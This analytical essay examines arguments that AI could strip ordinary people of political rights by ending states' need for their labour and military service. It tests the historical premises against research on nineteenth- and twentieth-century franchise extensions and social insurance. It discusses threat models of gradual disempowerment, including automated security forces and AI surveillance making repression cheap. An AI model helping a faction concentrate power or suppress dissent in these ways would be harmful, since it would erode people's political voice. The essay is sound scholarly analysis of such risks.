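# Labor bargaining power and the extension of political rights in AI disempowerment arguments

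## The disempowerment argument and the history it relies on

Several writers on AI risk argue that ordinary people gained votes, schooling and welfare because governments and employers needed them, and that AI endangers those gains by ending that need. The argument is part of a wider worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without a sudden takeover. The argument depends on a reading of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when European states extended the franchise (the legal right to vote) to new groups and began to insure workers against sickness and old age.

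### Votes and social insurance in Britain and Germany

Britain took almost a century to reach universal suffrage. In 1832 Earl Grey's government, under popular pressure, widened the franchise and gave parliamentary seats to industrial towns such as Manchester and Birmingham, according to UK Parliament's *1832 The Great Reform Act*. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, estimates that no more than 16.6% of adult men were registered to vote in 1847, and probably nearer 15%, since some men qualified in several constituencies. At most about one in five men were registered in England and one in thirteen in Ireland. A second Reform Act in 1867 roughly doubled the electorate of England and Wales to two million men, and after a third in 1884 about 60% of men could vote. The largest increase came in 1918, when Parliament enfranchised nearly all men over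 21 and women over 30 who met a property qualification. The electorate rose from 8 million to 21 million, according to UK Parliament's *Women get the vote*. In 1928 women gained the vote on the same terms as men.

Germany gave most men a vote early, but for decades their representatives had little control over the government. From the founding of the Empire in 1871, men over 25 elected the Reichstag, the national parliament. Laws and budgets needed its consent, but the Kaiser appointed the chancellor, who could govern without a parliamentary majority. According to the Bundestag's *The Empire (1871-1918)*, that changed only in October 1918, when the country was close to military collapse. The electoral law also excluded women, soldiers on active service and anyone receiving poor relief, so only about 20% of the population could vote in 1871, according to DW's *150 years of the Reichstag, German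 democracy*.

Social insurance began in this half-democratic Germany. Otto von Bismarck, the Empire's first chancellor, introduced insurance against sickness in 1883, work accidents in 1884, and old age and disability in 1889, according to the US Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck*. Britain's first state pension, in 1908, paid five shillings a week to poor people over 70 who passed a test of character. About 500,000 people were eligible, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Old-Age Pensions Act*. In 1911 Parliament added health insurance for industrial workers and unemployment insurance for some trades, as described in the University of Edinburgh's *National Insurance Act*.

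*Enfranchisement and Representation* (Larcinese, 2023) cites 1994 work by the economic historian Peter Lindert for the observation that wider voting rights arrived close in time to public education, higher social transfers, labour-market reform and income taxes. The gap was a generation or so. Germany's sickness insurance came twelve years after the first Reichstag election, and Britain's pension came 24 years after the third Reform Act. Larcinese warns against inferring causation from this pattern, because countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to settle much, and because governments often pass several reforms together.

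Lindert (2004) himself draws a causal conclusion in *Findings*, where he argues that there was little social spending before the twentieth century mainly because so few people had a political voice. British poor relief illustrates this. It was relatively generous from 1782 to 1834, and the cuts of 1834 and 1870 fit the changing self-interest of those who did have a voice. The 1834 cut came two years after the first Reform Act enlarged the electorate. A larger electorate could still go with less help for the poor because what mattered was who could vote, and most of the qualifications for voting rested on property.

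*Explaining the Rise of Social Transfers Since 1880* (Lindert, 2004) again gives democratization the largest role, alongside ageing populations, globalization, rising incomes and a shift in the sympathies of middle-income voters. It does not list the state's need for workers or soldiers. That need may still have contributed to democratization itself, as a reason for rulers to extend the vote, and the AI argument concerns this earlier step.

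### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. States and firms needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. That need caused rulers to extend political rights, schooling and welfare.
3. The same need keeps those gains in place today.
4. AI will remove the need.
5. Nothing else will do the work that the need does now.

If all five premises hold, people stand to lose what they gained. Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims. Premise 3 is about the present, but the only way to test it is to look at places and periods where the need shrank. Premises 4 and 5 are forecasts, though the claim that nothing else will protect people's rights depends on a view of what has protected them so far.

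Indispensability means that rulers or employers cannot get what they want without the cooperation of ordinary people. Bargaining power is the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening to withhold cooperation or otherwise make refusal damaging. History gives a strong reason to distinguish the two. States have depended on people to grow food, pay taxes and fight for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time those people had no vote. Dependence alone therefore cannot explain why the franchise widened in the nineteenth century. For the argument to hold, something about that dependence must have changed. Perhaps states began to want workers who could read or recruits who were willing to fight, or perhaps people in factories and cities found it easier to act together.

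The argument also has a logical gap. Its conclusion follows from the last three premises alone. The claim that need *caused* the extension of rights serves only as evidence that need *sustains* them, and that evidence is imperfect because a change can last after its cause is gone.

### How the texts put the case

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment of the state. They argue that governments serve their citizens' interests as a byproduct of depending on them for labour, taxes and military service. The need for an educated workforce and a motivated army gave states a reason to invest in schools and extend political rights. They add that even in autocracies, such investment helped bring about democracy after two generations, and they cite South Korea and Taiwan as examples.

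They describe two channels of popular influence: elections, which are visible, and the state's everyday dependence on people, which they think "may be even more significant". They reason that even democracies collect taxes and keep order mostly through voluntary compliance, and that every law depends on officials, judges and police officers who can use their own judgment. They hedge this claim and don't test it directly. A good test would need a country with working elections whose government needs little of its citizens' money or labour.

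AI would cut these ties in the economy, the security forces and the legal system. If AI systems produce most of the economy's output, tax revenue will come mainly from the profits they generate, and the government will lose a reason to cultivate its citizens' skills. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people's work. Governments today recruit soldiers and police from the population, so they cannot harm it too much, and those recruits can refuse orders. Automating the security forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let a state break up protests before they have any effect, leaving people without revolution as a last resort. If AI drafts and interprets the law, the law may grow too complex for citizens to use.

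Elections could continue through all of this, but a government that needs little from its citizens would risk less by ignoring elections and rolling back liberties. Kulveit and colleagues don't see taxing AI and paying everyone an income as an easy solution, because people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them.

The historical support for this argument is thin. For the claim about education and political rights, the January 2025 text relies on three works: Charles Tilly's 1990 book on coercion, capital and European states, Agustina Paglayan's 2022 article on the violent origins of public school systems, and a 2021 article by Babajide, Ahmad and Coleman on violent conflict and state capacity in sub-Saharan Africa. Going by their titles, the two articles seem a poor fit for a claim about the demand for skilled workers. The text does not cite Daron Acemoglu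 and James Robinson, whose influential model has elites extending the vote to head off revolution. This omission matters because, in their account, people must pose a threat to win the vote, whether or not they are economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues discuss uprisings as a check on governments, but not as a reason people got the vote.

In their April 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine examine the incentives of states and firms. They argue that powerful organizations care about people for two reasons: people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. A state that taxes its citizens' work earns more when they are more productive, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Technology firms offered scarce engineers free meals and laundry for a similar reason. Once AI can do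 the work, Drago and Laine argue, powerful actors "will lose their incentives to invest in people". They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

Some jobs might survive because people want a human to do them, and teaching is the usual example. Drago and Laine answer that demand for teachers would not matter, because a state that earns nothing from schooling has no incentive to pay for it. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse is taking hold if government revenue came to look more like Saudi Arabia's, with about 75% from a single resource.

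The answer about teachers works only if money is all that counts. By Drago and Laine's own account, people also matter because they vote, and parents with votes can demand schools that earn the treasury nothing. Drago and Laine partly concede this. They accept that good government alone can break the resource curse, as it did in Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, but they doubt that many countries could copy it. They put less trust in revolt, because a regime that buys off an angry public with welfare can return to repression later, and because AI surveillance and armed drones would make uprisings easier to detect and defeat. The first reason is an example of a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because its maker will have no reason to keep it later. They conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping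 the curse. This is an exception to the series' premise that nothing can replace a state's need for its people, and much then depends on whether democracy can survive once that need is gone.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, a literature review for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, gives five separate reasons why AI might undo democracy:

- Rulers would gain less from a broad franchise, because they would no longer need mass military service or a large educated workforce.
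- Autocrats would become better at processing information and making decisions, which used to be one of their main weaknesses.
- AI could favour whoever has the fewest scruples about deploying it.
- A military advantage could entrench autocrats and make coups less likely.
- Inequality could rise, which makes further democratization less likely.

Only the reason about soldiers and workers depends on people being indispensable. The others would be a worry even if everybody kept their jobs, so evidence that the need for labour never won anyone a vote would not refute them. The reason about inequality concerns what democracy costs the rich. Where the gap between rich and poor is wide, voters have more to gain from redistribution and the wealthy have more to lose, especially if they cannot move their capital abroad. Automation might intensify this conflict, since taxing people who live on investment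 income to support people who have no work to give up would disrupt production less than redistribution does now.

Von Knebel also separates why democracies survived from why they arose. They arose for reasons that include economic growth with falling inequality, the need for large armies and the value of educated workers. They then lasted because they did better than autocracies at growth, at war and at handling information. This differs from the idea in the other two texts, because a ruler might have no personal need of contented citizens and still lose out to states that have them. The evidence is mixed, though. Von Knebel cites studies on both sides of whether democracies are more innovative, and concedes that small samples and confounding factors make it hard to generalize.

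One detail in the paper counts against the story about workers. Educating a workforce takes decades to bring returns, and the benefit is spread across all employers, so no single factory owner has much reason to support it. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, largely because democracy correlates only weakly with an armed citizenry. That seems a poor test, since a government can fear crowds and strikes in a country where few households own guns, and the paper focuses from the outset on transitions led by rulers rather than revolutions.

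### Three kinds of leverage

These texts often treat at least three kinds of dependence on the people as one, though AI could affect each to a different degree or at a different time.

The threat of revolt is the prospect that people without political power will overthrow those who hold it. They do not need to be economically useful to do this, since an unemployed crowd can still storm a palace. German social insurance was a response to such a threat. According to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Health insurance!*, better-off Germans feared a revolution from the Marxist workers' movement, and Bismarck responded by restricting the Social Democrats while offering workers basic protection against illness, accidents and old age.

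A state needs soldiers most when it relies on a mass army, one drawn from a large share of the population, usually by conscription. The usual example is the British reform of 1918. Before it, men could vote only if they had lived in the country for the twelve months before an election, so many soldiers serving abroad had lost their vote. UK Parliament calls this an influential consideration, alongside the suffrage movement and the growth of the Labour Party. It is unclear whether this was leverage in the strict sense, since a state can give soldiers the vote out of gratitude or embarrassment without their threatening to withhold anything.

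Bismarck's laws also illustrate the need for workers and taxpayers. Besides heading off socialism, he wanted to keep workers healthy so that the economy would run at full efficiency, according to the Social Security Administration. The laws therefore fit two kinds of leverage, and we can't tell from their dates which weighed more with him. The difference matters for AI because, if fear moved him, replacing factory workers with machines would leave that pressure in place, at least until other machines replaced the police.

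With each kind of leverage, what causes rulers to grant a right may differ from what stops them withdrawing it. The war was one cause of the 1918 Act. After the war ended, the state needed far fewer soldiers, but Parliament did not take the vote back from the men. In 1928 it extended the franchise again, to millions of women who had never been liable for military service. The need for a mass army may have helped men win the vote, but something else was keeping it in place by 1928.

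## The threat of revolt

The best-known account of how the threat of revolt won people the vote is Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They ask why the rich would let poor people vote when poor voters can be expected to tax the rich. They argue that the rich in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden feared a revolution and could not prevent one by giving up less.

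### Why the poor trust a vote and not a promise

The model has a rich elite and a poor majority, who make up a share $\lambda$ of the population. At the start of each period, here called a year, everyone learns whether a revolution could benefit the poor. The elite then either extends the vote to the poor, or keeps power and decides how much to tax and hand out. The poor then choose whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax.

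In a quiet year, a revolution would destroy everything worth taking, so nobody attempts one. In a threat year, which comes with probability $q$, a fraction $\mu$ of the country's capital $H$ would survive and the poor would share it. Each poor person already owns capital $h$, which includes skills and land. A unit of capital earns $A$ a year, and next year's income counts $\beta$ times as much as this year's. If they expect no transfers, the poor revolt in a threat year when

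$$\frac{\mu A H}{\lambda(1-\beta)} > \frac{A h}{1-\beta}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{\mu H}{\lambda} > h.$$

The left side is what a poor person would get from a share of the surviving capital, and the right side is what that person already has. The condition is easier to meet in a more unequal country. It does not measure how useful the poor are to the rich, who in this model would earn just as much if the poor did no work.

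The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it will make concessions to prevent one. Transfers to the poor are the cheapest concession because the elite has to pay them only in years when revolt is a threat. But the poor expect the payments to stop once the threat has passed. If such years are rare, even the highest tax the elite could collect in them would not fund transfers large enough to prevent a revolution. Extending the vote to the poor solves this commitment problem by letting them set taxes in years without a threat as well.

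In an example with invented numbers, a poor person gets 1 a year without transfers, 1.5 with them and 1.4 after a revolution. Income next year counts 0.9 times as much as income this year, so 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. Revolution is worth 14, and the vote, which secures transfers every year, is worth 15. Transfers paid only under threat are worth $10.5 + 4.5q$, counting from a threat year, where $q$ is the chance of a threat in each later year.

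| What the poor get | Threat in 1 year out of 5 ($q = 0.2$) | Threat in 4 years out of 5 ($q = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers only in threat years | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Revolution | 14 | 14 |
| The vote | 15 | 15 |

In this model, the elite has to extend the vote to workers when the threat of revolt is rare, because transfers then fall short of what a revolution offers. If the threat is frequent, transfers are just enough to prevent a revolution, and the elite keeps power without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that this looks paradoxical, since a well-organized working class is then less likely to be given the vote.

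The original result had a single dividing line, at about $q = 0.78$ with these numbers. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) revised it in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a published comment on the correction, the change concerns their Proposition 1. Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), now present a version with a middle zone. At $q = 0.5$, for example, the elite could pay transfers this year and leave the vote until the next threat. If the poor believed that, the offer would be worth about 14.6 to them and they would accept it. But at the next threat the elite would want to postpone again, and transfers without an eventual vote are worth only 12.75. Neither granting the vote at once nor always postponing it is stable. Instead, the elite extends the vote with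 some probability, and revolutions sometimes happen. In the illustration this zone runs from about $q = 0.26$ to $q = 0.78$, so the two cases in the table still hold, but the model no longer predicts a peaceful reform whenever transfers fail.

### Welfare without democracy in Germany

Acemoglu and Robinson use the paradox to explain Germany. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had a strong labour movement and by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, while Britain and France had no strong socialist parties. Yet Britain and France democratized, while Germany introduced social insurance instead. They argue that German workers could expect the benefits to continue because their movement would still be there to demand them. Germany democratized in 1918–19, when military defeat and economic collapse made revolution far more likely.

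Germany does not fit Acemoglu and Robinson's model closely. Most German men could already vote when sickness insurance began, so they did not get welfare instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson reasonably treat the Empire as an oligarchy because landlords controlled voting in the countryside. If so, however, the legal right to vote did not carry the power it has in their model.

The 2000 model also leaves out repression. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on how capitalism survives its crises, treats Bismarck's mix of social insurance and a ban on the socialist party as the prototype of buying off revolt. An effective ban would have made the threat of revolt rarer, giving workers less reason to trust that the benefits would last. Workers might still have trusted the benefits because they were written into law. Acemoglu and Robinson note at the end of their paper that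 social security programmes seem harder to cut than other kinds of redistribution, and they wonder whether governments sometimes created them as a commitment. If so, a welfare law can provide some of the commitment that the vote provides, and the model distinguishes too sharply between the two.

Russia allows a better test because the comparison is between districts of one country. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) compares how much representation peasants received in the local self-government institutions created during the tsarist Great Reforms with how often they had rebelled in the decade before. Peasants got less representation where unrest had been more frequent, which is what the model predicts and many rival theories do not. However, the paper also finds that later redistribution did not follow the pattern that the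 commitment mechanism implies, so the model's prediction may have held for some other reason.

### If the elite can take the vote back

All of this depends on Acemoglu and Robinson's explicit assumption that the elite cannot withdraw the vote once it has extended it. They grant that coups happen, but argue that shutting people out again is difficult once they have the vote and have formed parties.

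Suppose instead that the elite can cancel the vote in the first quiet year without losing anything. The poor then get 1.5 in threat years and 1 in quiet ones, as they would with transfers, so the vote is no more believable than a promise of transfers. At $q = 0.2$ the vote is worth 11.4 to them instead of 15, and they revolt.

The vote can still prevent a revolution even if the elite has some chance of abolishing it in each quiet year. If the poor can revolt or win it back at the next threat, then with the same numbers, the chance of abolition must be below about 10% a year.

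Elites have sometimes taken back the vote after granting it. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the year after. Even where the vote survives, the rich can offset its effects. Acemoglu's slides include a later model in which landowners respond to democracy by spending more on influence. In the basic version, their extra spending exactly cancels what citizens gained, so landowners get the labour laws they want as often as before. His example is the American South, where the repression of black workers continued after they were freed and given the vote.

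The model of revolt assumes that rights, once granted, are not withdrawn. This is a serious gap for the AI argument, which includes the claim that people's usefulness keeps their rights from being withdrawn. Acemoglu's slides still list the question of why transitions to democracy are not reversed as one to answer.

### Evidence from revolutions and riots

For Britain, Acemoglu and Robinson rely mainly on the order of events. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832. In the 1850s the House of Commons largely opposed further reform because it saw no need for it, but it passed the second Act a year after the Hyde Park riots of 1866. They also quote Earl Grey, who told Parliament that his reform was meant to prevent revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting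 the evidence.

The 1832 Act also poses another problem for the model. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. In the model, extending the vote to a group too small to give the poor a majority has no value as a commitment. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that one could add a middle class to the model. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, answer more specifically that revolutions need leaders, and a small extension could win over the middle-class radicals who might have led one.

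Aidt and Jensen's paper is the broadest statistical test of the theory. Because the threat of revolution is hard to measure, they used revolutions in other countries, reasoning that news from abroad encouraged rebels at home and frightened their rulers. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 largest for the main analysis. An event counted only if it involved at least two armed blocs with substantial popular support, each controlling important parts of the state for a month or more. Some versions of the analysis give more weight to events in nearby countries or countries with related languages.

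Aidt and Jensen found that, in a sample of 12 Western European countries, one more revolutionary event abroad was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. In a separate analysis of when reforms happened, it was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of reform. They also give a long-run effect of about 30 percentage points, but in a model like theirs that is the effect of one extra revolution every year, not of a single uprising.

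One objection is that liberal ideas spread across Europe with the news of revolution in 1848, so those ideas, rather than fear, may have prompted reform. Differences between countries and between years explain 98% of the variation in the simple count of revolutions abroad, which leaves little variation for estimating the effect. When Aidt and Jensen weighted events by distance and allowed for a separate shock in every year, the effect remained but was significant only at the 10% level, or at the 5% level with a one-year lag. Controlling for the number of prominent liberal writers in each country did not weaken it. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones (income, schooling, urbanization, war and others) to explain away the main result. This is decent evidence that fear of revolution advanced reform, but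 it doesn't show whether the commitment problem was the reason, because the main test does not separate temporary threats from lasting ones.

During the Swing riots of 1830–31, English farm labourers burned ricks and smashed threshing machines. In a 2015 study of the 1832 Reform Act, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election, which was fought over reform. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform. Fear of revolt therefore seems to have led the few men who already had the vote to extend it to people rather like themselves. The labourers who had rioted gained almost nothing from the Act.

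### Quarrels within the elite

Other economists think elites had their own reasons to share the vote. In Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico's 2004 model, politicians who face a small electorate win by handing out favours to small groups. That becomes too expensive when the electorate is large, so they have to compete by offering things that benefit everybody, such as clean water. The members of the elite who lose out on favours therefore gain from a wider franchise. Acemoglu lists this among the more credible alternatives to the revolt theory. In a related idea that Humberto Llavador and Robert Oxoby proposed in 2005, the elite is split between economic interests such as land and industry, and a party extends the vote to people who will back its side's policy.

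Acemoglu and Robinson argue against the simplest theory of this kind, that parties extend the vote to win elections. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 Act and lost the election of 1868. The Act had increased the electorate by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. Acemoglu and Robinson think that both parties saw reform as unavoidable and were fighting over its terms. This is persuasive about Disraeli, but it doesn't count against Lizzeri and Persico's theory, which doesn't require the reforming party to win. Aidt and Jensen's results are weak evidence against that theory, since the effect of revolutions abroad remains after controlling for urbanization, a rough proxy for the demand for public services.

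The explanations can also be combined. Fear may have determined whether there would be a reform, while rivalry determined who got the vote. Fear does not explain every extension of the vote, however. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute votes for women in Britain mostly to changed attitudes, because the suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, doubts the premise, shared by most of these theories, that incumbents gave up power on purpose.

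If elites extended the vote largely because they were competing with each other, some of its protection comes from that rivalry rather than from the usefulness of people's labour or the fear of revolt. This protection would last as long as some factions gain from a large electorate, and AI would threaten it mainly by putting power in fewer hands.

### Automated work and automated repression

The model already describes an elite with no economic use for the poor, so it is convenient for studying AI. If machines make most people's skills worthless, $h$ falls. If they also make the country richer, $H$ rises. Both changes make the condition for revolt easier to meet, because people have less to lose by revolting and more wealth to seize. A revolt needs numbers and coordination, and people without jobs can supply both. The Swing rioters, for example, attacked machines that were taking their work.

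Automation might make it harder for people to coordinate a revolt, because workplaces bring together people with the same grievance, and workers whose jobs no longer exist cannot strike. Years in which revolt is a credible threat could then become rarer. But automating work would not by itself remove the leverage people gain from that threat.

Acemoglu's slides add repression as a third option for the elite, which always stops a revolt but costs everyone part of their income. The elite pays for repression only in threat years, but it pays for democracy every year. With the illustration's numbers and $q = 0.2$, the elite does better with repression unless a year of it costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a year of democracy. The rarity of the threat, which made the vote necessary, therefore also makes repression attractive. Greater inequality makes repression more attractive too, because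 the poor would vote for higher taxes and the rich would pay more to avoid them.

In these terms, Kulveit and colleagues' argument about automated security forces and surveillance is that the cost of repression will fall sharply. This would weaken the threat of revolt even in a country where everyone still had a job. It would also remove a protection for people who already vote, since a government that took away their vote would no longer have to fear the next year in which revolt became a serious threat.

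Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that writers on gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues, describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their accounts, he argues, feedback loops only make things worse. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, possibly well before it arrives, and to divide into blocs that live off the AI industry and blocs that it has pushed aside. He points to strikes by Hollywood writers, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data as early signs. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who he thinks may organize better than the textile workers of 1811 did.

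Jedlička is right that resistance is the normal response to this kind of disruption, but he concedes that the direct impact of the Luddite and Swing revolts he cites was often short-lived. He acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss revolt and assume an AI-equipped security apparatus would contain it. He calls that treatment peripheral but does not show that the assumption is wrong. Showing that people will resist is not enough, because Kulveit and colleagues assume that the resistance will fail.

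The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. If large numbers of people mobilize while governments still depend on human police and soldiers, they pose the kind of temporary threat that wins institutional concessions in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. They would then need concessions that a government could not easily take back once its police were automated.

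## Mass armies and the vote

Conscripts can hurt their rulers without overthrowing them, by deserting or fighting badly. If ordinary men won the vote because they had this power, the AI disempowerment argument is correct that rulers extended the vote because they needed people, and not only because they feared them.

### Bargaining over men and money

Kulveit and colleagues credit Charles Tilly's 1990 book with the idea that states became more inclusive because they relied on their people. Tilly argued that European rulers built states largely as a side effect of preparing for war. They needed men, money and supplies, and the people who had them resisted giving them up. Force was expensive, so rulers also bargained, conceding assemblies, legal protections and eventually wider rights in return for taxes and recruits. They bargained with more of the population once they replaced mercenaries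 with recruits from among their own subjects.

Tilly's account supports what Kulveit and colleagues say about taxes and soldiers. It gives less support to their claim about educated workers, who are not central to his argument. It is also not mainly about the right to vote. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, list Tilly among scholars who stress war but focus on other changes, such as the growth of a state's capacity to tax and administer. A state can greatly increase that capacity without letting anyone vote. Tilly distinguished rulers who had to deal with merchants and cities from those who, as in Russia, relied on landlords to force men and grain out of serfs. Russia needed its peasants as soldiers, but they could not refuse to serve, so they had little bargaining power and got little in return.

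Even the link from war to bargaining is open to dispute. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders face rivals at home, so they extract as many resources as they can regardless of how strong foreign competition is. If so, war explains less about when rulers started to bargain.

The states formed after 1945 that Tilly discusses are closer to the AI case. Many of them got weapons and training from a superpower, so their rulers could build strong armies without first bargaining with the population.

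### When an elite pays soldiers with the vote

Ticchi and Vindigni supply the step from war to the franchise that Tilly's account lacks. In their model, a rich elite can force the poor majority into the army but cannot easily tell who is fighting hard. A soldier makes the effort only if

$$\beta\,\pi\,(V-\hat V)\;\ge\;c .$$

Here $c$ is the cost to him of fighting hard, $\pi$ is the chance that the army catches him if he doesn't, and $\beta$ is, as before, the weight on next year's income. A soldier can expect $V$ from next year on if his record is clean, but only $\hat V$ if the army has caught him, because he then loses all future transfers. Without transfers a soldier has nothing to lose by shirking, so nobody fights hard, the country is defeated, and everyone loses part of their income for good.

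During a war the elite can offer soldiers nothing, promise them transfers, or promise to give them the vote after the war. If it breaks a promise, the soldiers will not fight in the next war. Every war leads to an unstable peace, when another war is fairly likely, and then perhaps to a stable one. Promising transfers creates a commitment problem because the elite would have to keep paying them in a stable peace, when it is most tempted to stop. It has to extend the vote only once, during the unstable peace, when it may soon need the soldiers again.

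Suppose that democracy would cost the elite 10% of its income every year, and that soldiers will fight only for transfers almost as large. The chance of war next year is 30% just after a war and 5% in a stable peace, and $\beta$ is 0.95. With these invented numbers, the outcome depends on what a defeat would cost the elite:

- **Less than about 17% of its income:** it makes no concession, because after the war it would rather risk losing the next one than pay.
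- **Between about 17% and 22%:** it extends the vote.
- **More than about 22%:** it pays transfers and keeps power, because defeat would be so costly that soldiers can trust it to go on paying.

The theory predicts that if fighting takes little effort, the elite will not offer the vote, only transfers or nothing. It also predicts no concession to ordinary people if the army is professional.

Ticchi and Vindigni use the model to explain why countries took different paths. Prussia had no natural borders and faced extreme danger. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, it abolished serfdom and introduced conscription, and Germany later added social insurance, but the elite kept control. Britain and the United States, which were protected by the sea, faced less danger and extended the vote. Twentieth-century wars in Latin America and Africa were too limited to force elites into economic or political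 concessions.

These cases are weak evidence, because Ticchi and Vindigni use each country's geography to judge how much danger it faced, rather than measuring the danger. Their opening list of countries that adopted universal suffrage around the world wars includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which were neutral in the First World War. They also accept that fear of revolution and quarrels within the elite explain the British reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884. Their theory therefore applies in Britain mainly to the 1918 reform, when most men could already vote.

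The model also has the same gap as Acemoglu and Robinson's, since it assumes that the elite cannot take power back.

### Payment for service or fear of returning soldiers

War could widen the franchise in two ways. Governments might give men the vote in exchange for service, because conscripts think it unjust to risk their lives for a state in which they have no say. Governments might also extend the vote because they fear a revolt by the large numbers of armed men whom conscription has brought together, who would be better trained than civilian rebels.

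Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, derive different predictions from exchange and from fear. If governments grant the vote in exchange for military service, it should go to men, who do the fighting, and should come during a war, when they are in most danger. Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917, for example, gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and soldiers under 21. Fear of soldiers turning on their government should produce wider democratic reforms and should matter most after the fighting ends, since soldiers who rebel during a war leave themselves exposed to the enemy.

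In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite promises the vote during the war and delivers it afterwards. The Kaiser promised equal voting rights in 1917, to take effect after the war. Germany's move to democracy in 1919 fulfilled that promise, but it also came amid a serious threat of revolution, so the timing does not clearly separate the two explanations.

Ingesson and colleagues tested the predictions on data from 1817 to about 2000, leaving out countries where all men could already vote. That left 1,371 country-years (one country in one year), with 47 extensions of the franchise to poorer men. The first was in Portugal in 1834 and the last in Brazil in 1985. A conflict counted as a war if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in twelve months. Conscription made a detectable difference only when combined with war. After controlling for income, urbanization, growth, rural inequality and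 dependence on natural resources, they estimated the chance of an extension in a given year as follows.

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the 11.9% figure differs significantly from the others. The pattern held in comparisons of each country only with itself over time, and in an analysis of countries that had introduced conscription in the previous five years.

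They found no link between conscription and women's suffrage once they added the controls. They also did not find that conscription made transitions to democracy more likely, even just after a war, or that it protected democracies from breakdown or coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its army still overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Recruiting from the whole population does not seem to restrain an army more than hiring professionals does, although Kulveit and colleagues see soldiers' ties to the population as a restraint on governments. The comparison cannot show what would happen with automated forces, since both kinds of army consist of people.

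The main result comes from an analysis with controls that covers only 837 country-years and about 25 extensions. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about a dozen of those extensions came in or just after a year of war with conscription. The estimate implies that war raised the odds of reform about seven times as much in countries with conscription as in countries without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 48. So there probably is an effect, but its size is very uncertain. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the calculation treats countries that reform during the same world war as separate pieces of evidence.

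The null result for fear is even less certain. The data are compatible with conscription making the odds of a transition to democracy just after a war twelve times higher or twelve times lower. Ingesson and colleagues conclude that exchange explains the evidence better than fear. Their positive result supports exchange, but the null result is only weak evidence against fear.

Wars and conscription were not randomly assigned. Ingesson and colleagues measured both a year before the reform, which reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of the reform for a cause of it. But a government in a desperate war may introduce conscription, ration food and extend the vote, all to hold the country together. Conscription would then predict reform without causing it.

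Scholars have used Germany to support both theories. Ingesson and colleagues attribute the vote for all men in 1871 to conscription and the war with France. Ticchi and Vindigni cite Germany as evidence that an elite can raise a mass army without giving up power. Both accounts are partly right, since men could vote for a parliament that did not control the government, but Germany can hardly be a clear example of both theories.

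### Women's war work in Britain

Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and the 1918 Act removed the property requirement for men to vote. David Lloyd George, who was prime minister when the Act passed, wrote in 1923 that conscription had made people see the injustice of forcing millions of men to risk their lives for "a policy which they had no share in fashioning". He was a politician writing after the event, and he describes a moral claim more than a threat to stop fighting.

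Ingesson and colleagues say that British women got the vote in 1918 mainly because of their part in the war effort. Ticchi and Vindigni likewise count factory work as military effort, since women replaced men who had gone to the front. But the 1918 Act excluded women under 30, including many who had worked in munitions factories. French women also worked in war factories, and they did not get the vote until 1944. War work alone did not secure the vote, though the war may have given British politicians a reason to drop their opposition to a suffrage movement that was already strong.

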